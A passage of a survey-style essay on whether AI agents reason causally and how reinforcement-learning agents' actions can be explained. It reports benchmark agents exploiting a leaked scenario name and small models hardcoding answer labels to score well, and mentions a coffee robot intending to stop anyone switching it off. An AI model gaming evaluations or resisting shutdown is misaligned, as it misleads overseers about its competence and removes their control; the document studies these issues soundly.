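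| A full log, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| A full log and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| A full log only | 37–77% |

So the models could find the decisive result in a long log and draw the right conclusion from it, as long as somebody told them what results to expect from each fault. When they had to work out those expectations themselves, their accuracy fell sharply, to between 51% and 74%, where guessing between two faults would score 50%. When they had only the log, they had to choose from dozens of possible faults.

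Making those predictions means working out what value each trait would have under a given intervention if a given fault were present. In the greenhouse, this takes one line of arithmetic. In the gene network, the agent first has to infer from its experiments how the genes affect one another, and Gogleva and colleagues suggest that the agent may have failed because it lacked such a causal model. EvoSCM did poorly when it had to write its hypotheses as ordinary text instead of equations, which fits this explanation.

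Two details complicate this account. The models had to answer within 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which left little room to work through 22 experiments under two hypotheses. Qwen 3.5 also did better when it had to name the fault without help (77%) than when it had to choose between two (53%), which is hard to explain if predictions are the only obstacle.

The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive evidence. When they were given a single result and both faults predicted nearly the same reading, they correctly called it undetermined only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer, even though the difference was smaller than the noise. An agent that does this in a live session will treat some uninformative experiments as informative.

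### Correct predictions from an incomplete model

The CausaLab experiments of Yang and colleagues test prediction and understanding separately. An agent receives records of crystals' properties and resonance frequencies, produced by a hidden structural causal model. It can change one crystal's properties and observe the effects. It must then predict a second crystal's frequency and state the causal links behind it.

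The researchers scored the stated links with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the agent lists every true link and no false ones. With six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting did as follows:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Records and its own interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent made better predictions with the worse causal graph. This is possible because it could see all the second crystal's other properties, so it only needed the equation that gives the frequency from its direct causes. It could ignore links between the other properties, such as whether temperature affects conductivity. Those links would matter if someone heated the crystal.

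An agent can also learn the structure of a causal model without learning its equations. Yang and colleagues kept the same four-variable graphs but replaced the straight-line relationships with quadratic ones. The smaller GPT-5-mini found the links about as well as before, but its correct predictions fell from 48% to 24% because it got the equations wrong.

When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it run its own, its prediction accuracy on the four-variable problems rose from 48% to 90%, but it recovered fewer of the causal links.

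Many of the failures came from stopping too early. Successful and failed agents alike left about half of their interventions unused, so unused interventions do not fully explain the failures. Failed runs, unlike successful ones, tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Having agents check their hypothesis against their own data before answering raised accuracy on the four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

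### The antenna trap

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent misleading observations, whereas in the gene networks and the crystals the agent sees the result of every experiment. The agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect seven parts, including the engine, the cockpit and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most 10 batches, and it can inspect the damage only on those that come back. It then submits a final design and a written explanation, and the game flies 1,000 drones of that design.

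In one family of scenarios, bad weather destroys antennas. A working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Most of the returning drones therefore have broken antennas, and the obvious response, strengthening the antennas, gets more drones shot down.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trap. Suppose the weather breaks half the antennas, and 80% of drones with a broken antenna survive but only 40% of those with a working one. Out of 100 drones, 40 return with a broken antenna and 20 with a working one. Strengthening the antenna so that only 10% break lowers survival from 60% to 44% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%), while weakening it so that 90% break raises survival to 76%. An agent could discover this by sending out two batches of drones that differ only in the antenna and comparing how many return.

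The agent faces selection bias because whether it sees a drone depends on what it is trying to learn about. Other scenarios in the game involve hidden confounders or noisy measurements.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while random designs averaged 52% and the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. More reasoning didn't reliably help; GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

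The written explanations were much worse than the designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, which required the agent to identify the mechanism and avoid the trap. In the scenarios built around a hidden confounder, only two sessions produced a near-optimal design, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

Three other language models graded these explanations, and they agreed only moderately about the causal criteria. An agent that understood the antenna but explained it badly would also lose credit. But the designs show some of the same confusion. In about 10% of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried an antenna setting in the best range (5 or below) and then submitted one of 10 or more. An agent that knew why weak antennas help would have had little reason to do that. In one session, Opus 4.5 got 70% survival with a setting of 5 and went back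 to 10.

Some agents succeeded by learning about the scenario from its name instead of from the drones. In early runs, the software accidentally revealed scenario names such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift", which contain a lot of information about the scenario. Agents from 13 models repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of runs. Survival in those runs was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed the leak. Their main results come from the corrected version.

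### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks than those involving invented genes and imaginary drones. The tasks included identifying dissolved metals with reagents and flame tests, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and running molecular simulations. They collected more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

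For a sample of these runs, they analysed the agent's written reasoning (its trace). A language model labelled each step as, for example, stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and recorded which steps drew on which others. In 68% of the traces, the agent did not use some of the evidence it had gathered. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. In 26%, it revised a belief because of contrary evidence.

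Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models under study. In a check of 25 traces, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The method also can't detect evidence that influenced an agent without appearing in its written reasoning.

Unused evidence is not always a fault. The rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, and the leading agents did very well on the simpler versions of those tasks. The 60% rate in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying, because success there depends on using the evidence.

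Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model can't fix these failures by itself. In their statistical analysis, the choice of software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. The analysis compared only two standard ways of letting a model call tools, and neither required the model to keep rival hypotheses or write down predictions. It is good evidence that ordinary agent software makes little difference, but not evidence about software designed to enforce hypothesis testing, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gains from EvoSCM's procedure.

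### Results from newer models

Some of these failures may already be out of date, because newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, and the best models in the gene-network experiment diagnosed far more faults than the worst. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two more recent ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a different and larger problem.

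Each agent received simulated medical data on 54,000 people, including heart scans, genetic variants and the levels of 2,941 proteins with anonymous labels. It had to work out which proteins cause a heart disease and whether a drug should raise or lower them. In 19 of the 20 simulated populations, two to six proteins caused the disease. Others only seemed to, for instance because the disease raised their levels. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent also had money to buy experiments that suppressed a protein and measured the effect on the heart and survival.

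In six of the populations, a single genetic variant controlled two proteins, only one of which caused the disease. The medical data couldn't show which one, so finding out required an experiment. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tested the causal protein in 14 of the 24 runs where they could have. In one of those 14 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol suppressed both proteins and named only the one whose suppression changed the outcomes.

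This looks better than the near-random choices of experiment in the gene networks, but the two tasks aren't directly comparable. In the more expensive type of experiment, suppressing a protein that plays no part in the disease nearly always gave a result of exactly zero. The agent therefore didn't need to calculate what each hypothesis predicted, which is the step the models failed at in the gene networks.

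The same agents missed a harder kind of pair, found in fifteen populations, in which one protein has an effect that appears mainly over five years and the other is harmless but follows the later disease. No agent tested either protein in any of these pairs, although the more expensive experiment would have detected the delayed effect. Margolis and colleagues think most of the leading agents' remaining errors involve candidates the agents never identified. A data error may have made these pairs harder to identify, because the follow-up heart scans showed the wrong disease in 9 of the 15 populations.

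More money for experiments barely changed the two leading models' scores either, even though they spent over 90% of the largest budget. They found 64% of the causal proteins on average but scored only 40 and 35 out of 100 overall, partly because they rarely identified why a misleading protein was misleading. But when the disease was raising a protein's level, Opus 5 rejected the protein for the right reason in 31 of 42 runs, compared with 4 of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

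Agents read most of their experimental results. In 124 of the 143 runs with an experiment, the agent referred back to the result in later code, and in 84 it changed its conclusion.

An agent could score well despite poor reasoning. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each found exactly the right proteins in one run by looking for correlations. They wrote some of the labels in their answers directly into the code, without any analysis to support them, and still scored 75 out of 100. Margolis and colleagues warn that anyone who trains agents on such scores should also check how the agents reached their answers.

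### When the repair works anyway

Finding the cause doesn't matter for a single repair that works and that nobody will repeat or build on. A doctor can bring down a fever without knowing what caused it, and an ideal reward maximiser won't spend resources on a diagnosis that would never change what it does. The gene-network experiments don't test whether a wrong diagnosis matters later, because they check each rescue in the same organism under the same conditions. To measure how much it matters, someone would have to change the organism afterwards and see which rescues still worked.

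The drone game gives some evidence that agents do better later when they understand why a design works. Chen and colleagues looked at designs that had kept 75% to 85% of drones alive in the small test batches. In sessions that met all the criteria for causal reasoning, survival in the final flight of 1,000 drones was 3.0 percentage points higher than in the test batches. In the other sessions, it was 4.5 points lower. Presumably many of those designs had just been lucky in a small batch, and an agent that knows the mechanism has a reason to doubt a lucky result. But very few sessions showed good causal reasoning, so this comparison rests on a small group.

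A repair can also improve everything the agent measures and do harm elsewhere. Every population in the drug experiment contained a protein that makes heart scans look better while raising the risk of death. An agent judged only on the scans would have received full marks for recommending treatment through this protein. Opus 5 proposed it as a cause of the disease in 44 of 60 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. They usually, but not always, warned that treatment through it would shorten lives. Every time Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B proposed it, they claimed that it was beneficial.

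Other people may also rely on the diagnosis. Opus and Sonnet rescued all 20 medium-difficulty organisms, whether their diagnoses were right or wrong, so a successful rescue by those models gave no information about whether the diagnosis was correct. A biologist who read that G008 was faulty and then saw the organism recover would probably still take the recovery as confirmation.

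## Explaining the outcome an action is expected to have

The language models that investigated gene networks could write down their hypotheses about what was wrong. Most reinforcement learners output only actions, so finding out what outcome they expected requires a separate method.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Most present methods for explaining a whole policy, and 90 present methods for explaining a single action. In 54 of those 90, the method identifies the features of the current situation that led to the action, often by highlighting parts of a screen image. For the greenhouse agent, such a method would highlight the thermometer reading of 4. The grower would learn what the agent reacted to, but not what it expected closing the vent to achieve.

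The other methods explain an action by its outcome, and they differ in what they need and what they leave out:

| Explanation | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Important features of the situation | The policy, and usually a way to vary its inputs | What the action should achieve |
| Causal chain from action to reward | A causal graph with equations | How the agent came to prefer the action |
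| Future states the agent learned to expect | A record kept during training | The causes of those states |
| Simulated consequences | The policy and a simulator | Any mistaken expectations the agent has |
| Expected reward, split by type | A reward designed in separate parts | The events that produce the reward |
| Intended outcomes | A causal model of the agent's beliefs, or a way to fix outcomes and watch the agent | How the action brings the outcomes about |

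### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain actions with an action influence model, a structural causal model that includes the agent's actions. Each variable in the model has a separate equation for each action that can influence it.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building an army and destroying the opponent's. The agent has four actions, and the graph has nine variables. The number of units in the agent's army depends on its supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains new units, so the arrows from depots and barracks to army size are labelled with that action.

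The method has three stages:

1. A person draws the graph, showing which variables affect which others under each action.
2. During training, the software stores the agent's experiences and uses regression to fit the equations. Each time the agent builds a supply depot, for example, the software updates only the equation that relates depots to workers under that action.
3. When someone asks about an action, the software follows the arrows from that action to the variables at the end of the graph, which represent the rewards.

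The full answer to "Why did you do that?" lists every variable in the graph on the way from the action to the reward. In a large graph this would be too long, so the software keeps only the first variable the action affects, the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables.

To answer "Why not do something else?", the software works out a second chain for the alternative action and keeps only the variables whose values differ between the two chains. Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the best number according to the equations is three. The software answers that building a depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

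Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations were good enough by using them to predict the agent's next action. They found the variable furthest from the value its equation predicted, and assumed the agent would take the action linked to that variable. With the best type of regression for each task, these predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, 70% to 86% of the time in four simpler tasks, and only 57% of the time in a walking task with continuous actions, which the method can't handle properly.

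### Testing the explanations on people

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people online and divided them into four equal groups. Each person watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group got no explanations. The other three could ask "why" and "why not" questions, and each got a different type of answer. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

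| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people who only watched the clips had learned very little about the agent. The group given ordinary causal chains did significantly better than both the group given no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group told only which variables mattered (p = 0.034). The group given more detailed chains did not do significantly better than either of those two groups. People did only slightly worse on clips where they had to combine chains they had seen separately.

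Participants also rated the causal chains as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but they didn't trust the agent significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If the agent plays badly, a good explanation arguably shouldn't increase trust in it.

### What the graph leaves out

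Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the graph beforehand. They argue that deciding the direction of each arrow is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that people can check those decisions against data. This may be true of a game with nine variables, but deciding the directions would be much harder for a gene network whose structure nobody knows.

The graph also models the environment rather than the policy. Suppose one greenhouse agent closes the vent because it predicts that this will warm the air, and another chooses its actions by tossing a coin. After enough nights, the software will fit almost the same equations for both and explain that each closed the vent to make the greenhouse warmer. The explanation describes closing the vent as "more desirable", but the software never uses the scores or predictions that determined the choice.

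### Learning the graph from data

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Their software records the variables that describe each state, the agent's action, and what happens next. It then tests each possible arrow from an input u, which is part of the current state or action, to an output v, which is part of the next state or an outcome:

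u → v if v still depends on u when all the other inputs are held fixed

In the greenhouse, the software would compare nights with the same weather and the same heater but different vent settings. The temperature differs by 6 degrees between these nights, so the software would draw an arrow from the vent to the temperature. The gardener's logbook contains no such pairs of nights, but an agent that explores would produce them.

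A neural network then learns to predict each output from its causes. It also learns weights for how much each cause matters under a given action, and the software drops any cause whose weight is too small. The result is a graph for that action, much like an action influence model. The method also works for continuous actions, such as opening the vent partway.

To explain an action, the software simulates the most likely future under the agent's policy and links the graphs for successive steps. It then finds every path from the action to the rewards the user asked about. A path can therefore extend over several nights. For example, replacing the heater tonight means it will work tomorrow, which will raise the temperature and earn a reward then.

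An agent can also plan with this model. Yu and colleagues report that agents trained this way perform almost as well as agents that use ordinary, densely connected models. They argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. This is plausible for an agent whose choices depend on the model. For a model-free agent, the model's arrows describe only the environment, as they do in Madumal and colleagues' model.

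The method assumes that variables at the same time step don't affect each other directly. If the greenhouse records one reading per night, the graph can't show that warmth dries the air during the night. It also can't include a cause that nobody records, such as the heater's condition.

### Equal scores, different futures

Another approach is to find out which future states the agent itself expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that it is impossible in general to work this out from a Q-learner's scores after training.

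Suppose the heater is dead on an ordinary night, a new heater costs nothing, and the agent earns 1 for a warm evening and another 1 for a warm night. In the evening it closes the vent, which raises the temperature from 4 to 10. At midnight it has two good options:

- It can leave everything alone, so the temperature stays at 10.
- It can replace the heater, so the temperature rises to 10 + 8 = 18.

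Either option earns the second reward, so closing the vent scores 1 + 1 = 2 in both cases. A grower who sees this score can't tell whether the agent expects a new heater by morning. The scores at midnight don't help, because both options score 1.

Yau and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar fork, where two routes lead to the same total reward. They state it for any problem with more than one optimal policy. If there is only one optimal policy, someone who knows how the environment works can usually predict where the agent will go by following the highest-scoring action at each step. But this shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

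### Keeping a record during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is to keep a second table alongside the scores. For each state and action, this table, which they call a belief map, lists how often the agent expects to reach every other combination of state and action. Whenever the agent updates a score, it also updates the matching entry H(s, a):

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

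Here 1(s, a) marks a visit to the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest score in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero, the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward, always equals the agent's score.

For the two midnight options, the entries for closing the vent would be:

| Situation and action | Reward | Expected visits if the agent will leave the heater | Expected visits if it will replace the heater |
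|---|---|---|---|
| Evening: close the vent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Midnight: leave everything alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Midnight: replace the heater | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score for closing the vent | | 2 | 2 |

The score is still 2 in both cases, but the grower can now see which future it stands for.

The table can also reveal an agent's mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it tended to stop taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Simulating the game would have shown what happens when the agent takes another card, but not what the agent wrongly expected to happen.

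In a taxi-driving game, they compared the maps for the agent's best and second-best actions. In one situation, the two actions led to different but equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi in the same place.

The guarantee that the two tables match doesn't apply to deep neural networks, which start from random values, although Yau and colleagues still got useful approximations from them. A complete belief map can also be too large. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 combinations, so its map has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a small set of human concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned.

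Even a complete belief map only lists the situations the agent expects. It doesn't record how one causes another, so it can't show why closing the vent warms the greenhouse.

### Simulations and separate rewards

In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues proposed explaining an agent's choice by contrasting its expected consequences with those of an alternative. They estimate these consequences by repeatedly running the agent forward from the same state, as Yau and colleagues describe. This requires no special record during training. But if the agent has learned something false, the simulation will show the true consequences and hide the mistake.

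In reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019, the designer splits the reward into parts and the agent learns a separate value for each. Suppose there will be 10 cold nights, each warm night is worth 1, a new heater costs 4, and the old one is equally likely to be dead or working. The choice on the first night then looks like this:

| Part of the reward | Close the vent | Replace the heater | Advantage of closing |
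|---|---|---|---|
| Warm nights | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the heater | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The grower can see that the agent prefers the vent both because it expects more warm nights and because it avoids the cost of a heater. The table doesn't show how closing the vent produces warm nights. If warmth were the only thing rewarded, the reward would have no parts to separate. Yau and colleagues note that their method can be combined with this one to show which future states contribute to each part of the reward.

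### Two answers from the greenhouse agent

To compare two of these methods, suppose a grower asks, "Why close the vent rather than replace the heater?" The agent has seen many nights at 4 degrees. The heater was dead on half of them and the weather was cold on the other half, but nobody recorded which nights were which.

An action influence model, adapted to the greenhouse, would have one equation for each action. Closing the vent always adds 6 degrees. Replacing the heater adds 8 degrees half the time and nothing the other half, so the regression settles on an average of 4. The answer would be:

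*Closing the vent stops it from cooling the air, which should raise the temperature to 10 and earn the reward. A new heater would warm the air only to 8, which is too cold.*

Yau and colleagues' method, with the resulting temperature counted as a final state, would give a different answer:

*Closing the vent leads to 10 degrees. Replacing the heater leads to 12 degrees half the time and 4 degrees the other half.*

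The first answer includes a causal path, but the temperature of 8 is an average that never occurs. A grower who trusted this answer would conclude that a new heater could never be enough. Yu and colleagues' networks predict a probability distribution instead of a single number, but they assume a bell curve for quantities like temperature, so they would still give 8 as the most likely temperature.

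The second answer gives the right temperatures but no causes, so the grower can't learn from it that the result depends on whether the old heater still works. Neither method can explain this dependence unless it includes the heater's condition as a variable, even though the agent can't observe that condition.

### Which outcomes the agent intended

Closing the vent also makes the greenhouse more humid. A simulation or a belief map could list this among the expected consequences, but it isn't why the agent closed the vent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

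In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The agent intended the warmth, not the humidity. If the air were going to become humid even with the vent open, the greenhouse would still be at 4 degrees, so the agent would still prefer to close the vent. If the greenhouse were going to be warm even with the vent open, leaving it open would be just as good.

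Formally, the agent follows policy π, and Y is a set of outcomes. Y passes the test if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the total utility, or reward. Y must also be as small as possible, which prevents anyone from adding side effects to it. This allows for actions with several reasons. With the same rewards and costs as before, closing the vent is worth 10, and we can check what it would take to make replacing the heater just as good:

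| Guaranteed outcome if the agent replaces the heater | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|
| None | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Warm nights | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| No cost | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Warm nights and no cost | 10 |

The outcomes an agent intends depend on the alternative its action is compared with, just as the answer to a "why" question depends on its foil. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent closes the vent only to keep warm, but if the alternative is replacing the heater, it also does so to avoid the cost.

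The full definition also guarantees an outcome only where one is needed. If the old heater is broken, a new one will keep the greenhouse warm anyway, so only the cold-weather case needs a guarantee of warmth. This gives the grower a better answer than either of the two above: the agent closed the vent, rather than replacing the heater, so that the greenhouse would be warm even if cold weather was the problem, and to save the cost of a heater.

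The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends both to get the beans and to stop anyone switching it off, because if either outcome were guaranteed, the robot could skip the action that brings it about. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from the agent's decision to its utility that passes through that outcome. Humidity has no effect on the greenhouse agent's reward, so humidity fails this condition too.

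### Inferring intentions from behaviour

This calculation requires the agent's own causal model, which is rarely available. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version of the test, in which we fix an outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

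They apply the test to the CoinRun agents. The original agent ignored a coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running to the end of the level. The agent trained with coins in varied places changed its route, which shows that it did intend to get the coin.

The test was also tried on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was intended to get help to the user.

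The test went wrong in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome, so it broke Woodward's condition that an intervention must have its effect only through the variable we are testing.

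The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A simple thermostat that closes the vent below 10 degrees would stop closing it if we kept the greenhouse warm some other way. The test therefore counts the thermostat as intending to warm the greenhouse, even though it predicts nothing. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, but argue that it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

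In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) explain an agent's actions using only observations of the agent. They count how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next. A person then suggests a goal, and the method calculates the probability that the agent will reach it from its current state. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the method treats the goal as an intention. It can then answer "Why did you do that?" by showing that the action brought the agent closer to the goal or might improve its chances of reaching it.

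This makes guesses about an agent's goals testable, even without access to the agent's internals. But a high probability of reaching a state doesn't show that the agent acted in order to reach it. If someone suggested humid air as the greenhouse agent's goal, the method would give it a high probability because the agent closes the vent on every cold night, but Ward and colleagues' test would reject it.

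### How well people have tested these explanations

Many of these methods haven't been tested on the people they are meant to help. Saulières counts 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them included a user study. He argues that every method should have at least one.

Madumal and colleagues measured whether people could predict the agent's next action. Because a competent agent usually does what the game rewards, an explanation of how StarCraft II works could improve people's predictions even if it contained nothing true about how the agent chooses. Similarly, people who had learned from a causal graph that touching the coin earns the reward would predict the CoinRun agent's moves well in the training levels, but badly once somebody moved the coin.

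## Whether an explanation gives the agent's real reason

An explanation can help people predict an agent's actions even if it leaves out whatever makes the agent take them. The same problem arises with people. Suppose a grower closes the greenhouse vent on a cold night. She knows this will warm the greenhouse and keep the neighbour's cat out, and she wants both, but she may have acted for only one of these reasons.

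The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account of this difference in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, its two main claims are that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind, and that this combination is the agent's reason for acting only if it causes the action. Davidson thought that showing an action to be reasonable doesn't explain it until we add that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". He took this "because" to be causal, mainly because he saw no real alternative.

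*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning a consensus among his contemporaries that reasons could not be causes. But *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that a causal theory can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by saying that some reasons are stronger, which its opponents can say too. This dispute matters less for an artificial agent, because someone responsible for the agent wants to know which of its beliefs would have to change for it to act differently, and that is a causal question whichever side is right about reasons.

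### People's reports of their own reasons

People can be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

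Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

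Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the causes of their choices, and instead apply a general theory of what usually causes what and report whichever influence seems plausible. Studies of bystanders fit this account. People are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that other people's presence would make no difference.

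On this account, people correctly report what influenced them when the influence is noticeable and plausible. A correct report is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider with the same theory of what influences people could have given it. A correct report of an influence that the theory wouldn't suggest would be better evidence.

These experiments don't tell us how often people are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was widely cited but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

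*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that people who use the stocking study to dismiss introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might correctly report that she chose a pair because it felt softer, without knowing that its position had made it feel that way.

### True of the world, true of the agent, or persuasive

An explanation can be true of the world, true of the agent or persuasive, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose three agents explain what they did with the vent on a night when the heater is working and the weather is cold:

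| Explanation and circumstances | True of the greenhouse? | True of the agent? | Persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing the vent adds 6 degrees." The agent looks up past rewards, and the gardener's logbook shows warmer nights with the vent open. | Yes | No | No |
| "Opening the vent adds 6 degrees." The agent acts on an equation with the wrong sign, and the grower knows that vents let heat out. | No | Yes | No |
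| "The heater has failed, so I closed the vent." The agent looks up past rewards, and the grower has worried about the old heater for months. | No | No | Yes |

A thermometer can show whether the first two explanations are right about the greenhouse, and growers can say whether an explanation persuades them. Finding out whether an explanation gives the agent's real reason requires an experiment on the agent.

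### Changing the belief behind the action

The most direct experiment is to change the belief that the explanation cites and see whether the action changes as the explanation implies. Reversing the sign in the greenhouse agent's equation is one such change, but a good test uses several, including some that should make no difference. Suppose the agent explains that it closed the vent because this would raise the temperature from 4 to 10 degrees, which is enough for the reward:

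| Change to the agent's beliefs | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|
| Closing the vent adds 5 degrees | No reason to close it, because 9 degrees is too cold |
| Closing the vent adds 7 degrees | The agent still closes it |
| Closing the vent removes 6 degrees | No reason to close it |
| Closing the vent makes the air drier, not more humid | The agent still closes it |

An agent that looks up past rewards will close the vent in all four cases. This matches what the explanation implies in two of them, so those two alone would be poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

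The test can miss a real cause if another cause would have been enough by itself. Suppose the agent has an equation and a table of past rewards, and it closes the vent if either favours doing so. When both favour closing it, the action stays the same if you only reverse the equation or only erase the table. Someone who tried these changes separately would wrongly conclude that neither the equation nor the table mattered. Changing both at once reveals the mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional possible cause, so ten possible causes have 1,024 combinations.

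The altered agent may also be in a state unlike any it encountered in training. Few neural networks store a belief as a single number, so researchers usually have to edit a pattern of activity, and the network might never produce the edited pattern by itself. If the agent then behaves strangely, it may be malfunctioning rather than acting on a new belief. If its behaviour doesn't change, the edit may have failed to alter the belief. It's safer to make changes that could happen naturally, such as fitting a weaker vent and telling the agent about it.

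A belief can also cause an action without being the reason for it. As Speaks recounts, Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Similarly, suppose the agent's software crashes whenever the agent concludes that the heater is dead, and a safety device then shuts the vent. Changing the belief about the heater would change whether the vent closes, so that test alone would suggest that the agent closed the vent because it thought the heater was dead. Changing the agent's equation as well would expose the mistake, because the safety device would shut the vent even if the equation implied that this would cool the greenhouse.

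### Training an agent to listen to itself

These tests require someone to find and edit the agent's beliefs. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz instead trained agents to state their beliefs in messages that people can read and change.

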